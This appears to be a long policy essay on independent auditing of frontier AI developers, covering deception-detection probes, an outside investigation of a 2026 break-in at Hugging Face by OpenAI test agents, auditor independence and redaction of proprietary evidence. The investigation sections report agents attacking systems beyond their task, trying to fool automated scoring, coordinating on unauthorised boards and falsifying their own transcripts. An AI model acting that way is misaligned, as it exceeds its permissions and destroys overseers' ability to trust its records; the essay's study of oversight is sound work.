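Extra transcripts slightly reduced performance on new lies for probes that could see hidden layers, and access to those layers reduced performance on the changed answers. The probes may have partly learned to recognise when someone had told a model to lie, rather than when the model was lying. An auditor could therefore have deep access, get excellent results on the available examples, and still miss the deception that matters. METR had a similar concern that Anthropic's methods might not detect a higher level of risk.

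The experiment leaves a lot unproved. The classifiers in the first two tasks were tiny, took five inputs and learned from artificial data, so nobody should apply those figures to a frontier model. The language models were much larger, but their lies came from a benchmark. A probe also can't follow up a strange answer or ask an engineer what happened. It did have an advantage over most auditors, because the researchers knew which replies were lies and could train it on them. They acknowledge that another method might do better with the same resources. They did not test what documents, logs, interviews or time would add.

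Their recommendation is modest enough to hold despite these limits. They want rules to specify access, data and computing power together, according to what the auditor is trying to find out. A fairness auditor who can't see inside a model might accept thousands of extra queries instead. Someone checking for substituted answers should not, because outputs alone wouldn't help, however many there were.

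### Six days at OpenAI

An outside auditor may not know what evidence exists, and has to ask the company for it. This was a constant difficulty in the investigation of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes in unusual detail what OpenAI let the investigators see.

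The roughly 1,300 transcripts included the agents' raw written reasoning. OpenAI also supplied more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. The investigators spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could ask for more data but could not search the company's systems themselves.

OpenAI restricted the inquiry to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May and continued to compromise OpenAI's infrastructure after 13 July, but both subjects were out of scope. The inquiry also excluded the company's safeguards, its plans to fix them, and the quality of its own investigation.

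The seven agreed questions covered which models were involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration, and whether the test itself had contributed. OpenAI asked for the last one. The other six resembled questions that METR had proposed for such investigations the day before the agreement. The agreement did not include how training produces such behaviour, which METR had also wanted investigators to find out and, according to The Decoder, considered one of the central questions.

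The investigators could not query the main model either. About 95% of the agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI had not intended for production. The company said it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers couldn't use it. That is a reasonable precaution with a model that has just taken part in a break-in, but it prevented the most direct test of a cause, which is to run the model again with one thing changed and see whether it still misbehaves.

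### What the later visits changed

OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit. It first supplied about 80 transcripts and then about 200 more, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators could not tell at first how much was missing.

On the second visit, the investigators checked how complete their set of transcripts was. They took a random sample of 100 messages from the agents' message board, identified 15 that concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and looked for the transcripts of the agents that had written them, but found only three. OpenAI repeated the exercise with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then invited the investigators back and gave them nearly 1,200 transcripts from a simpler and broader search, some of which they already had. The investigators could now trace 93 of 100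 sampled messages to the exact action that had produced them, and concluded that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

The additional transcripts changed the findings. After the second visit, the investigators were still very unsure how sophisticated the agents' coordination had been. They learned only on the third visit that agents had successfully falsified entries in their own transcripts, and that a name they had thought referred to a project phase was an agent's name. A report written after the planned two days would have been based on a minority of the evidence, and the investigators would have had no reliable way to tell which conclusions were wrong.

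This is the best available example of the completeness problem that Brundage and colleagues describe. Encouragingly, the investigators discovered the gap by comparing two sets of records, without needing unlimited access, though they also needed a company willing to act on the result.

With the fuller data, the investigators found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on the board and about 700 had joined the attack. They also found that the agents already had a way to produce the test answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automated scoring worked so that they could fool it. Forlini (2026) explains in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the press had commonly described the attack as an attempt to cheat on the test.

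Agents often wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and some raised ethical objections, but this seldom stopped them. A search of the transcripts found three to six agents that had considered alerting a human, but none did. The investigators also concluded that the test had contributed to the attacks, because an estimated 30% to 40% of its targets could not be broken into in the required way, which pushed agents to look for ways to cheat.

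### Too much evidence to read

The transcripts contained about as much text as 10,000 novels, according to Semafor. The investigators therefore gave most of the analysis to AI agents, using about $400,000 in computing credits from OpenAI. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages, which were also hard to check. The investigators lacked the time to read and use much of the analysis from three of the twelve searches they ran across all the transcripts.

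The analysis agents made mistakes that the investigators believe a careful person would have avoided. One left out a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another described an agent's use of stolen credentials without making clear that this use was malicious. The analysis agents often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying.

They also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the incident. The investigators did not catch it lying, but they weren't confident they would have noticed if it had. *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported their warning that this dependence could weaken the investigation. Without AI, they could not have examined the evidence in the time available. The practical remedy would have been more people, more days, and perhaps a second company's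 model to check the first one's work.

The agents had also falsified entries in at least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%. The falsifications that investigators found were small, obvious experiments, but a skilful forgery would be hard to detect. Auditors usually worry that a company will alter its records, but here the system under investigation had altered them, apparently without the company's knowledge.

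### How people judged the investigation

OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the engagement. It allowed thirty direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, so the investigators paraphrased others, and it removed some details of how the main model was trained and used. Wijk and colleagues stand by their conclusions, but they admit that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future influenced some decisions about drafting and redaction.

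Critics thought three people and six days were far too few for an incident of this size. They also objected that OpenAI had chosen the dates and could edit the result, and some denied that the work was independent. Goyal and colleagues cite the short visits, the fixed questions, the unavailable model and the redactions as evidence that nobody has settled how much authority an auditor should have.

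METR defended the arrangement, saying it set "an excellent precedent for independent investigation of misalignment incidents". OpenAI had let outsiders in while its own inquiry was under way, and had twice invited them back. After the first visit, it chose not to assemble the broader data they proposed, saying this would take substantial extra time. For the third visit, it gave them a much fuller set of transcripts.

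The defenders' best evidence is OpenAI's own report, which came out on the same day. It covered a longer period and disclosed that the company had been unaware of the break-in for about a week. But Forlini noted that it omitted the instructions given to the agents and examples of their messages. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), Mowshowitz wrote that OpenAI's report mostly confirmed what people already knew and lacked self-reflection, especially about the company's decisions and safety culture. He found the outsiders' report far more revealing.

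The work was valuable, as its defenders said, but the critics were right about its limits. Within the agreed questions, the investigators corrected a widespread misunderstanding of the attack and were candid about the gaps in their evidence. They had no authority to check OpenAI's report, which they did not see before publication. The public still had only OpenAI's account of how training had produced these agents and whether the company's remedies would work.

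## Who chooses, pays and can overrule the examiner

The people who investigated the Hugging Face break-in took no fee from OpenAI but worked largely on its terms. Whether they were independent depends on which of at least five aspects of independence is meant: who selects the examiner, who pays, who sets the questions, who controls publication, and what personal or career ties the examiner has to the company.

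Companies usually choose their own examiners. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, says its members use outside assessments "where appropriate" to confirm safety claims, make the methods more robust or supply missing expertise. The company therefore decides when an outside assessment is appropriate. Even under the Illinois law, which requires an independent auditor, the developer hires the auditor.

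A developer that chooses its evaluators can also choose not to invite them back. Brundage and colleagues point out that evaluators need good relations with developers to see future models, and may therefore avoid findings that could jeopardize their access. The Hugging Face investigators acknowledged that this pressure exists even without payment.

An outside evaluator can also be free to reach any conclusion but have little say over what gets tested. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* distinguishes tests developed by governments, by governments with contractors, by outside groups with grants, and by AI companies themselves. An evaluator who runs a company's test can catch a false score but may not notice that the test leaves out the most dangerous ability.

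Control over publication varies even between the same two parties. For its first Frontier Risk Report, in May 2026, METR let Anthropic and three other developers decide which non-public evidence it could disclose but gave them no editorial control. Five months later, Anthropic had the right to veto publication of METR's review of Anthropic's own risk report, though it didn't use that right.

Personal ties are hard to avoid because many experts on frontier AI own shares in the companies that build it. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares directly in a company they audit, and require everyone else on the team to disclose theirs. They would let people who had recently left a developer do narrow technical work under someone else's direction.

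Auditors in other fields also limit how much of their income comes from any one client, typically to 10% or 15%. Such a limit would be difficult to meet in frontier AI because there are so few companies. If an auditor's only income were equal fees from six developers, about 17% would come from each.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The strongest evidence that these arrangements affect what examiners report comes from pollution audits of factories. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year field experiment with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, which they describe in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

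Since 1996, many heavily polluting plants there had been required to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured emissions and sent a report to the plant and the regulator. An audit firm could serve a plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose its certification for a false report. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit, while the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

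The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. About half kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy, giving the more accurate half of the auditors 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

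The colleges also took readings at some plants under the old system, and these showed that the ordinary audits were unreliable. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, whereas the colleges found that 59% did. The auditors' readings put 73% of plants in a narrow band just below the limit, where the colleges found 19%. Auditors seem to have often made up a figure that would pass without looking suspiciously good.

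Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported compliance in about 29% of readings. The new system cut this by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully at plants under the new one, so the improvement can't be due simply to more honest firms joining the experiment.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also had lower average pollution than the other plants, by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings are spread). The reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. This fits how Gujarat's regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was slightly over the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit.

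Because the researchers introduced the reforms as a package, the experiment can't isolate the effect of payment. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depended on one another. Without checks, auditors could keep the higher fee without doing better work. Without random assignment, they would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, and without an adequate fee they couldn't afford to do the work. Reported pollution at plants in the new system jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which is some separate evidence that the bonus had an effect, but that comparison was not randomised. The experiment was also too short to show whether auditors and checkers would eventually collude.

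3ie, a research funder that supported the study, reported that Gujarat's regulator was responding to the results by changing its rules to make audits independent.

### What would work for AI

Flat fees from a central pool would be the easiest part to copy. Random assignment would be harder because it relied on Gujarat having plenty of auditors. In the first year, 42 firms took part in the two systems, and more wanted to join the new one than it needed. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that the specialised organisations evaluating frontier AI safety probably had only a few hundred full-time staff between them. They also have different skills. SecureBio works on biological risks, for example, while Apollo Research concentrates on deception. A lottery among all of them could easily pick one without the right skills, and a lottery limited to suitable examiners might have only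 one or two entrants.

Someone other than the company could still choose the examiner. The assignment would probably have to last several years, as Duflo and colleagues suggest when an auditor needs a long time to learn about a client. The Hugging Face investigators needed three visits to get most of the relevant transcripts. But long assignments give examiners more time to become friendly with the staff they examine.

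Back-checks would work for some questions. A second team could rerun a biology test on the same version of a model, much as the colleges repeated pollution readings. But if an examiner concludes that a model probably has no hidden aims, no reliable instrument exists to check that conclusion, and nobody could pay a bonus for accuracy without knowing the right answer.

One way round this is to test the examiner on a case where the answer is known. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical scheme in which whoever employs an inspector secretly changes something, then sees whether the inspector reports it. An overseer of AI audits could arrange for a company to switch off a safety filter on one platform, under controlled conditions, or to train a model with a hidden flaw. An examiner who missed the planted problem would deserve less trust, but one who found it might still miss real problems, just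 as the lie detectors that Goyal and colleagues trained did poorly on unfamiliar kinds of lie.

Reputation may do more to keep AI examiners honest than it did for Gujarat's auditors, because a well-known evaluator has more to lose from writing a bad report. Duflo and colleagues accept that auditors can have stronger incentives to do good work in markets with few auditors, but add that recent American experience suggests these incentives aren't enough without regulatory oversight.

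### A small group of evaluators and funders

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a 2026 study, traces every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to the organisation that performed it and to that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were internal. The same outside evaluators appear in several developers' cards, and some receive money from developers whose models they help to evaluate. Most of the funding comes from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and this funding is significantly more concentrated than would be expected by chance.

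The mapping includes only what evaluators and funders disclose, so it could miss other payments from developers. It also can't show that the funding changed any result. A foundation with no stake in AI companies is a better source of money than the company being examined. But if several evaluators rely on the same foundation, they may share its assumptions about which risks matter, and they could all lose funding if it changes its priorities.

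### The Forum's conditions

Eight organisations, including METR, SecureBio and the research group Transluce, founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025 to agree on shared standards. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) is an open letter published on 18 September, after the heads of several AI companies had called for outside evaluators to work inside them. More than 100 people signed, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. They set five conditions:

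- AI companies must not own or govern the evaluator, have other significant business with it, or make any payment that depends on its findings. The evaluator keeps full editorial control and discloses possible conflicts of interest.
- Companies should admit several organisations with different expertise, and let them explain where they disagree with one another or with company staff.
- Evaluators should publish their methods, findings and terms, and be able to speak directly to the company's board. Redaction should be time-limited and protect only critical interests, such as intellectual property, privacy and security.
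- Companies must not retaliate over unflattering conclusions, including through lawsuits, and evaluators need funding that would continue after such conclusions.
- Evaluators should have the same access as the company's own highly privileged employees, except to sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties.

The signatories cite the Forum's AEF-1 standard as an example of how to set such terms. It requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on a developer. Brundage and colleagues call it the first set of standards for frontier AI evaluation, and cite it in support of letting evaluators choose their own methods and keeping payment separate from results. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) adds that the Forum's minimum conditions cover access to models and the recusal of people with a conflict.

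The AI Evaluator Forum cites work by Transluce, METR and SecureBio as early adoption of AEF-1. All three are founding members, so their adoption is weak evidence that other evaluators will accept the standard. METR's example, the Frontier Risk Report, is the most encouraging because four developers took part.

The letter's five conditions still let the company choose its evaluator. A developer could pay a flat fee to an evaluator it expected to be lenient, then choose another the next year if the report was harsh. Although the fee wouldn't depend on the findings, every evaluator hoping for work would understand that a harsh report could lose them future business. Guaranteed funding would reduce this pressure, though the signatories don't specify who should provide it. The Gujarat experiment addressed the problem directly by preventing plants from choosing their auditors.

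### METR's ties to Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, named METR as an example of an evaluator that could work inside AI companies and compared the arrangement to banking supervision. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answered that METR is too close to the company, too small and too easy to dismiss.

In a passage that Gyges quotes, METR disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it worked from a research centre that also hosted some of those employees. Gyges argues that rules for financial auditors would probably force METR to step aside. Gyges also notes that METR has about 35 staff while Anthropic has thousands, and that Anthropic could end METR's access at any time.

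METR states that it has not accepted money from AI companies and can't take donations from employees of frontier developers or at their direction. Its donors include the Audacious Project, Schmidt Sciences and the UK AI Security Institute, and it earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. But it uses a significant quantity of free tokens (the units in which companies sell the use of their models), which Gyges objects are worth millions of dollars. Free tokens are less troubling than cash because METR needs some access to models to do its job. However, METR also uses them for its own research and engineering, and would have to pay for them or do less if a company stopped supplying them.

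Gyges also traces an indirect financial connection between Anthropic and METR through Coefficient Giving, a large funder of non-profit work on AI. Gyges says its main backers are investors in Anthropic. Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. Coefficient once funded the organisation METR split from, and later funded a programme at the RAND Corporation that gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects that this money was meant for METR from the start, but concedes that there is no proof. The account includes no evidence that anyone attached conditions to the grant, but it does show that a ban on donations from employees does not cover other people with a financial interest in a company.

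METR has described its role more modestly than Amodei's comparison suggests. In an earlier statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it wrote that it had not intended to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. Unlike a bank supervisor, METR has no legal powers.

The best reply to Gyges is that an evaluator without legal powers needs expertise and trust to see anything important. People who understand how companies train frontier models have often worked with or befriended people at those companies. Developers also have to trust the evaluator to keep their secrets. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, the strictest of which keeps information from most of METR's staff.

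This trust has produced results. Although they are rivals, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all let METR test internal models and read the models' written reasoning for the Frontier Risk Report. METR's *June 2026 progress report* says the breadth of the analysis and depth of access let it put a limit on the risk without caveats that earlier projects had needed. A large accounting firm whose staff had no friends at Anthropic would look more independent, but it might see less and understand less of what it saw.

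METR has also criticised Anthropic in public, most seriously over the company's case for ruling out misalignment. This is good evidence that METR is not simply protecting its friends, but it can't show whether a more distant reviewer would have been harsher. In Gujarat, the colleges' readings provided that comparison. A second evaluator with the same access as METR and fewer ties to Anthropic could provide it here.

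Gyges's strongest point is that Anthropic has the power to end the arrangement. Trust may explain why a company admits METR, but it doesn't prevent the company from changing its mind. Anthropic could also end an arrangement with an evaluator that had no social ties to it.

### Levies, governments and overseers

Under a compulsory levy, AI companies would pay for examinations without choosing the examiner. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) sets out a plan in which companies would pay fees into a fund that neither they nor the examiners govern. Examiners would bid for each job by submitting a plan, and a committee would compare prices only among technically adequate bids. A company could object that an examiner had a conflict of interest or lacked qualifications, but couldn't pick a replacement.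 The fund would also keep a reserve for repeating evaluations, which neither the companies nor the original examiner could block.

The amounts need not be large. A 0.1% levy on a company's annual revenue of $500 million would raise about enough for a level 1 audit.

Kalkar and colleagues offer several precedents, but some are only partial. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the auditors of American public companies, collects compulsory fees from those companies, but the fees fund the PCAOB itself, and the companies still hire their own auditors. In every market Duflo and colleagues knew of in 2013, the audited party hired the auditor. In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority can appoint a "skilled person" to review a financial firm at the firm's expense. This is closer to what the proposal needs because the regulator can choose the reviewer even though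 the firm pays.

A voluntary pool would be quicker to create but weaker. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that developers contribute to a shared fund and that the Frontier Model Forum bring in the first money. An evaluator would no longer depend on any one company, but it would still depend on the industry. Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals about content on the company's platforms, has a similar weakness. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for the board, which still relies on further payments from Meta to continue.

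Brundage and colleagues also consider having insurers pay, since an insurer that must cover a company's losses wants an accurate estimate of the risk. This seems promising for ordinary failures, such as a data breach, but an insurer has less reason to worry about a catastrophe so large that it could never pay the claims. Brundage and colleagues recommend no single arrangement, because there is little evidence about how the alternatives perform, but they want progress towards one by the end of 2026.

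Government examiners would not need company money. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues for publicly funded institutes, protected by law from developers' influence, to write and maintain tests of frontier AI. It also calls for programmes to recruit and pay expert evaluators. The UK AI Security Institute already has more than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year, according to Brundage and colleagues, while its American counterpart has far less. Despite its public funding, the British institute still depends on developers for access. Governments can also cut budgets, cap salaries or avoid findings that embarrass an industry they want to promote.

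Someone else could check the examiner's work, whoever the examiner is. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit modelled on the PCAOB, with government-approved standards and the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Kalkar and colleagues want an oversight body to review a mix of randomly chosen evaluations, high-stakes ones and those that attract credible complaints. If a conclusion lacked support, the examiner would have to redo the analysis at its own expense. An examiner with serious or repeated failures would stop receiving new assignments.

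Such a body would come closest to Gujarat's back-checks, provided it could retest some conclusions as well as inspect the paperwork. It would have to recruit from the same small group of experts as the examiners, and would need its own rules about friendships, shareholdings and former employers. California took a first step in September 2026 with SB 813, which lets a state agency designate organisations that demonstrate expertise, independence and documented methods, but does not require any AI company to use them.

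## How far a proprietary system can be disclosed

Even an independent examiner will see things that the public won't. Developers are entitled to some secrets, so it matters what information each reason for secrecy covers, whom it is meant to exclude, and when it stops applying. A good reason for withholding information from a rival may not justify withholding it from an auditor.

### Reasons for withholding

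In American law, a trade secret is information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Training methods and data mixtures can fit this description. They are commercially useful to competitors, so trade secrecy is a weak reason for refusing an auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement and won't work for a rival. The claim to secrecy should also expire as the information loses its commercial value. A technique that gave a company an advantage two years ago may now be common knowledge, and competitors gain little from knowing how much electricity was used to train a model that the company has withdrawn.

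IBM's score of 95 on the Transparency Index counts against the general claim that a company can't survive commercially without secrecy. But IBM isn't competing to build the most capable models, so comparing the companies that are may give better evidence. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI scored between 14 and 46, and these scores should be closer together if competition determined how much they could reveal. When one of them publishes something that another calls a secret, the second company needs to explain why its case is different.

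A developer can justifiably withhold, for security reasons, the details of how it guards its model weights and of any flaw it hasn't fixed. Disclosure of a flaw usually needs only a short delay. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives the maker 90 days to fix one before publishing the details. Anthropic similarly closed a gap in its contractor platforms in April 2026 before describing it in August. A company that still won't admit to a flaw long after fixing it is using security as a pretext.

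Since the nineteenth century, cryptographers have tried to design ciphers that stay secure even if an enemy knows everything about them except the key. AI safeguards can't yet meet that standard. An attacker with a copy of the filter that blocks questions about biological weapons could practise against it in private until something got through. That is a good reason to withhold the filter, but it doesn't justify withholding its failure rate.

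Dangerous findings may never become safe to publish. If a model has explained a difficult step in making a pathogen, the transcript could be as harmful in ten years as it is now, and most auditors don't need to read it. But the number of questions in the test, the model's score, human experts' results and the threshold for concern don't reveal how to make the pathogen. Attackers might use a high score to choose a model, so a developer could reasonably delay publishing the score until safeguards are in place, but that wouldn't justify withholding it from a regulator.

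Users' conversations also need lasting protection, and removing names isn't enough. In 2006, AOL published about 20 million search queries with numbers in place of users' names, and reporters at the *New York Times* soon identified one user, a widow in Georgia, from her searches. Privacy therefore justifies keeping raw conversations from the public and from auditors who can do their work without them, but not withholding totals, such as how often a safeguard failed. It is also a weak reason to refuse auditors if the company already lets contractors read the same conversations to improve its products.

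A rival can copy some of a model's abilities by training another model on its outputs, a technique called distillation. Outputs can also reveal parts of the model itself. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, 2024) describes how carefully chosen queries recovered the entire final layer of two small OpenAI models for less than $20. As long as a model is worth copying, developers have reason to limit bulk queries and to hide word probabilities and raw reasoning from ordinary customers. Examiners often need this access, but a contract can forbid them to train a model on the results, and the company can log what they do. OpenAI gave the Hugging Face investigators its agents' raw reasoning, which shows that a developer can give some outsiders this kind of access despite the risk of copying.

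The last reason, preventing companies from gaming a test, is unusual because the questions must often be kept from the developer, which could train its model on them. An evaluator should therefore hide the questions from everyone who trains models until it retires the test, and can then publish them. The method and a few sample questions can be public from the start. A developer that wrote a test can't use this argument to keep the questions from its auditor, since the developer is the party most able to game the test and already has them.

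### State v. Loomis

The danger of accepting trade secret claims too readily was clear well before the current debate over frontier models. In 2013, prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, charged Eric Loomis in connection with a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without the owner's consent. His sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates a person's risk of reoffending from their criminal record and an interview. Loomis scored high on all three of its risk scales. The judge cited the scores among other factors and sentenced him to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

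Loomis could see his scores and the information that went into them, but not how COMPAS weighed that information, because its maker, Northpointe, treated the method as a trade secret. He argued that the court's use of the scores violated his right to due process because he couldn't check that he had been sentenced on accurate information, and because the scores described groups of offenders instead of him. He also objected that COMPAS considered his sex.

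The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence in July 2016. On accuracy, it reasoned that Loomis could check the public records and his own answers, and could dispute the resulting score. It found the sentence individual enough because the judge had other grounds for it and would have imposed the same one without COMPAS. The court accepted the use of sex as a factor because it made the predictions more accurate.

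The court also ruled that a judge may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and must give other reasons for the sentence. Any sentencing report that includes COMPAS scores must warn that the method is secret, that the scores rely on data about groups, that some studies have raised concerns about how the tool scores minority defendants, and that nobody had validated it on Wisconsin's population. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

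The reasoning about accuracy is the weakest part of the decision. Someone who checks the inputs still can't tell whether the formula treats them sensibly or how much an error changes the score. In *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* (2018), the legal scholar Rebecca Wexler describes Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner in New York who was refused parole after a high COMPAS score. He found an error in one of the answers on his assessment but couldn't show how much it had raised his score, because he didn't know the weights.

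A related problem is that the warnings call for caution without indicating how wrong a score might be or in which direction, so a judge who wanted to follow them would have to guess. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote in a separate opinion that the court's limited understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem in the case.

The best defence of the decision is that outsiders can test a secret formula by its results. Two months before the ruling, the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in a Florida county with their later records. Among those who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have been labelled higher risk. Northpointe answered that a given score predicted reoffending about equally well for both groups. People could argue about fairness in detail without seeing the formula, but Loomis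 could not learn from these group comparisons whether his own score was right.

Northpointe had reason to keep its method from competitors, but that didn't require hiding it from him completely, because an expert working for the defence need not have been a competitor. Wexler argues that courts can protect a company with an order that limits who sees the secret and what they may do with it, as they do in commercial lawsuits. The secret may also have been of little use to the justice system. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid reported in 2018 that a simple formula using only a person's age and number of previous convictions was as accurate as COMPAS.

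### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

Unlike Loomis, who had only a conclusion, readers of METR's November 2026 assessment of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic have part of the reasoning and know that an outsider has seen more of it. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use.

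*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that this access exceeded METR's expectations, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR controlled its own methods and conclusions. It saw scores for unreleased models but neither asked for nor received access to the models themselves.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the rate were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Much of the public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, that score has risen at about 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

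Readers can question this part of the argument. Brinsa explains that the interval covers uncertainty about each model's score but not the choice of models to include. Under other reasonable assumptions, METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. It fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers, which might mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. A reader could prefer any of these figures for reasons METR has published.

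Readers can also see how much the evidence for a lasting acceleration depends on models that Anthropic has used internally but not released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the scores of released models alone could suggest a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. The newer internal models make a lasting acceleration more plausible. Readers know these models' scores because METR published them, but can't test whether the scores are right.

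Outsiders have to take much more on trust about what is causing the acceleration. METR estimated that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of it but called the estimate substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's own staff disagreed about the share. If progress is now twice as fast and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, progress without AI's contribution would be about 1.2 times as fast as before. If AI is responsible for only half the increase, it would be 1.5 times as fast. The two shares have different implications for what happens as the models improve, and outsiders can't see some of the evidence METR used to choose between them.

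METR observed no bottleneck that would clearly stop AI from speeding up research much further, but Anthropic redacted the analysis, as Mowshowitz notes. He suspects that METR's redacted case for rapid acceleration is stronger than the public one. That inference is risky because METR itself warns that much of the redacted evidence is ambiguous.

METR's companion review of the August risk report is easier to use without the missing evidence. METR compared Anthropic's claims with a private version of the report and other internal data, and described every redaction that was important to its conclusions. But readers can't independently decide whether Anthropic had crossed its early warning threshold by July, which METR thought plausible, without measurements that only Anthropic and METR have.

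### A reassuring summary

The private version of the August report also gave a different impression of the speed-up from AI. According to Brinsa, the public version called it significant but short of a doubling. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below a factor of 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

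The public statement is a useful example because it reported the central estimate accurately and its wording protected no plausible trade secret. A public version will always contain less than a private one, but it shouldn't lead a careful reader to a noticeably different belief. An examiner can check this only by comparing the two versions.

Anthropic's reason for the November redactions, that the details could speed up its rivals, is harder to judge. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them on the same grounds. The reason could be about safety as well as commercial advantage, since anyone who thinks AI is advancing dangerously fast should hesitate to publish details that could speed it up.

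Anthropic would, however, have the same commercial interest in secrecy if there were no danger, and its stated reason is a stronger case for withholding techniques than measurements. A rival would benefit from knowing how to remove a bottleneck, but might benefit much less from knowing how much of the acceleration comes from AI. A government deciding whether to slow development would badly want that measurement. On Brinsa's reading, METR reported Anthropic's reason without endorsing it. METR wrote that the redactions left readers depending on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

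Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them as a condition of getting the assessment at all. He also supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the redacted material. That would give the evidence to people with legal authority, though they might not be able to interpret it.

### Judging redactions

METR's main protection for readers is that its terms for both November documents let it disclose whether Anthropic had used its right to redact, and whether any finding depended significantly on the removed material. Readers can then tell which conclusions are supported by published evidence and which rest on METR's word. These disclosures cover the effect of a redaction, but they don't settle whether Anthropic had a good enough reason for it.

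To apply them, an examiner has to know what was in the original. Anthropic supplied redacted and unredacted drafts for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). It also gave METR an unredacted version of its report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage people's work. METR (2026) reviewed two versions of that report, dated 11 February and 3 March. Its reviews discuss the redactions, and an added appendix explains how the reviews differ.

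A reviewer's statement about redactions may not cover important evidence that the company left out of the document entirely. In its updated review of Anthropic's February 2026 claims about automated research, METR noted that the company hadn't asked it to comment on any particular redactions. Anthropic's argument relied substantially on private test suites, internal monitoring and the staff survey, which the public could see only in summary. METR did not review whether it was appropriate to leave that material out. Ideally, an examiner would judge everything important that the public can't see, whether it was redacted or never included.

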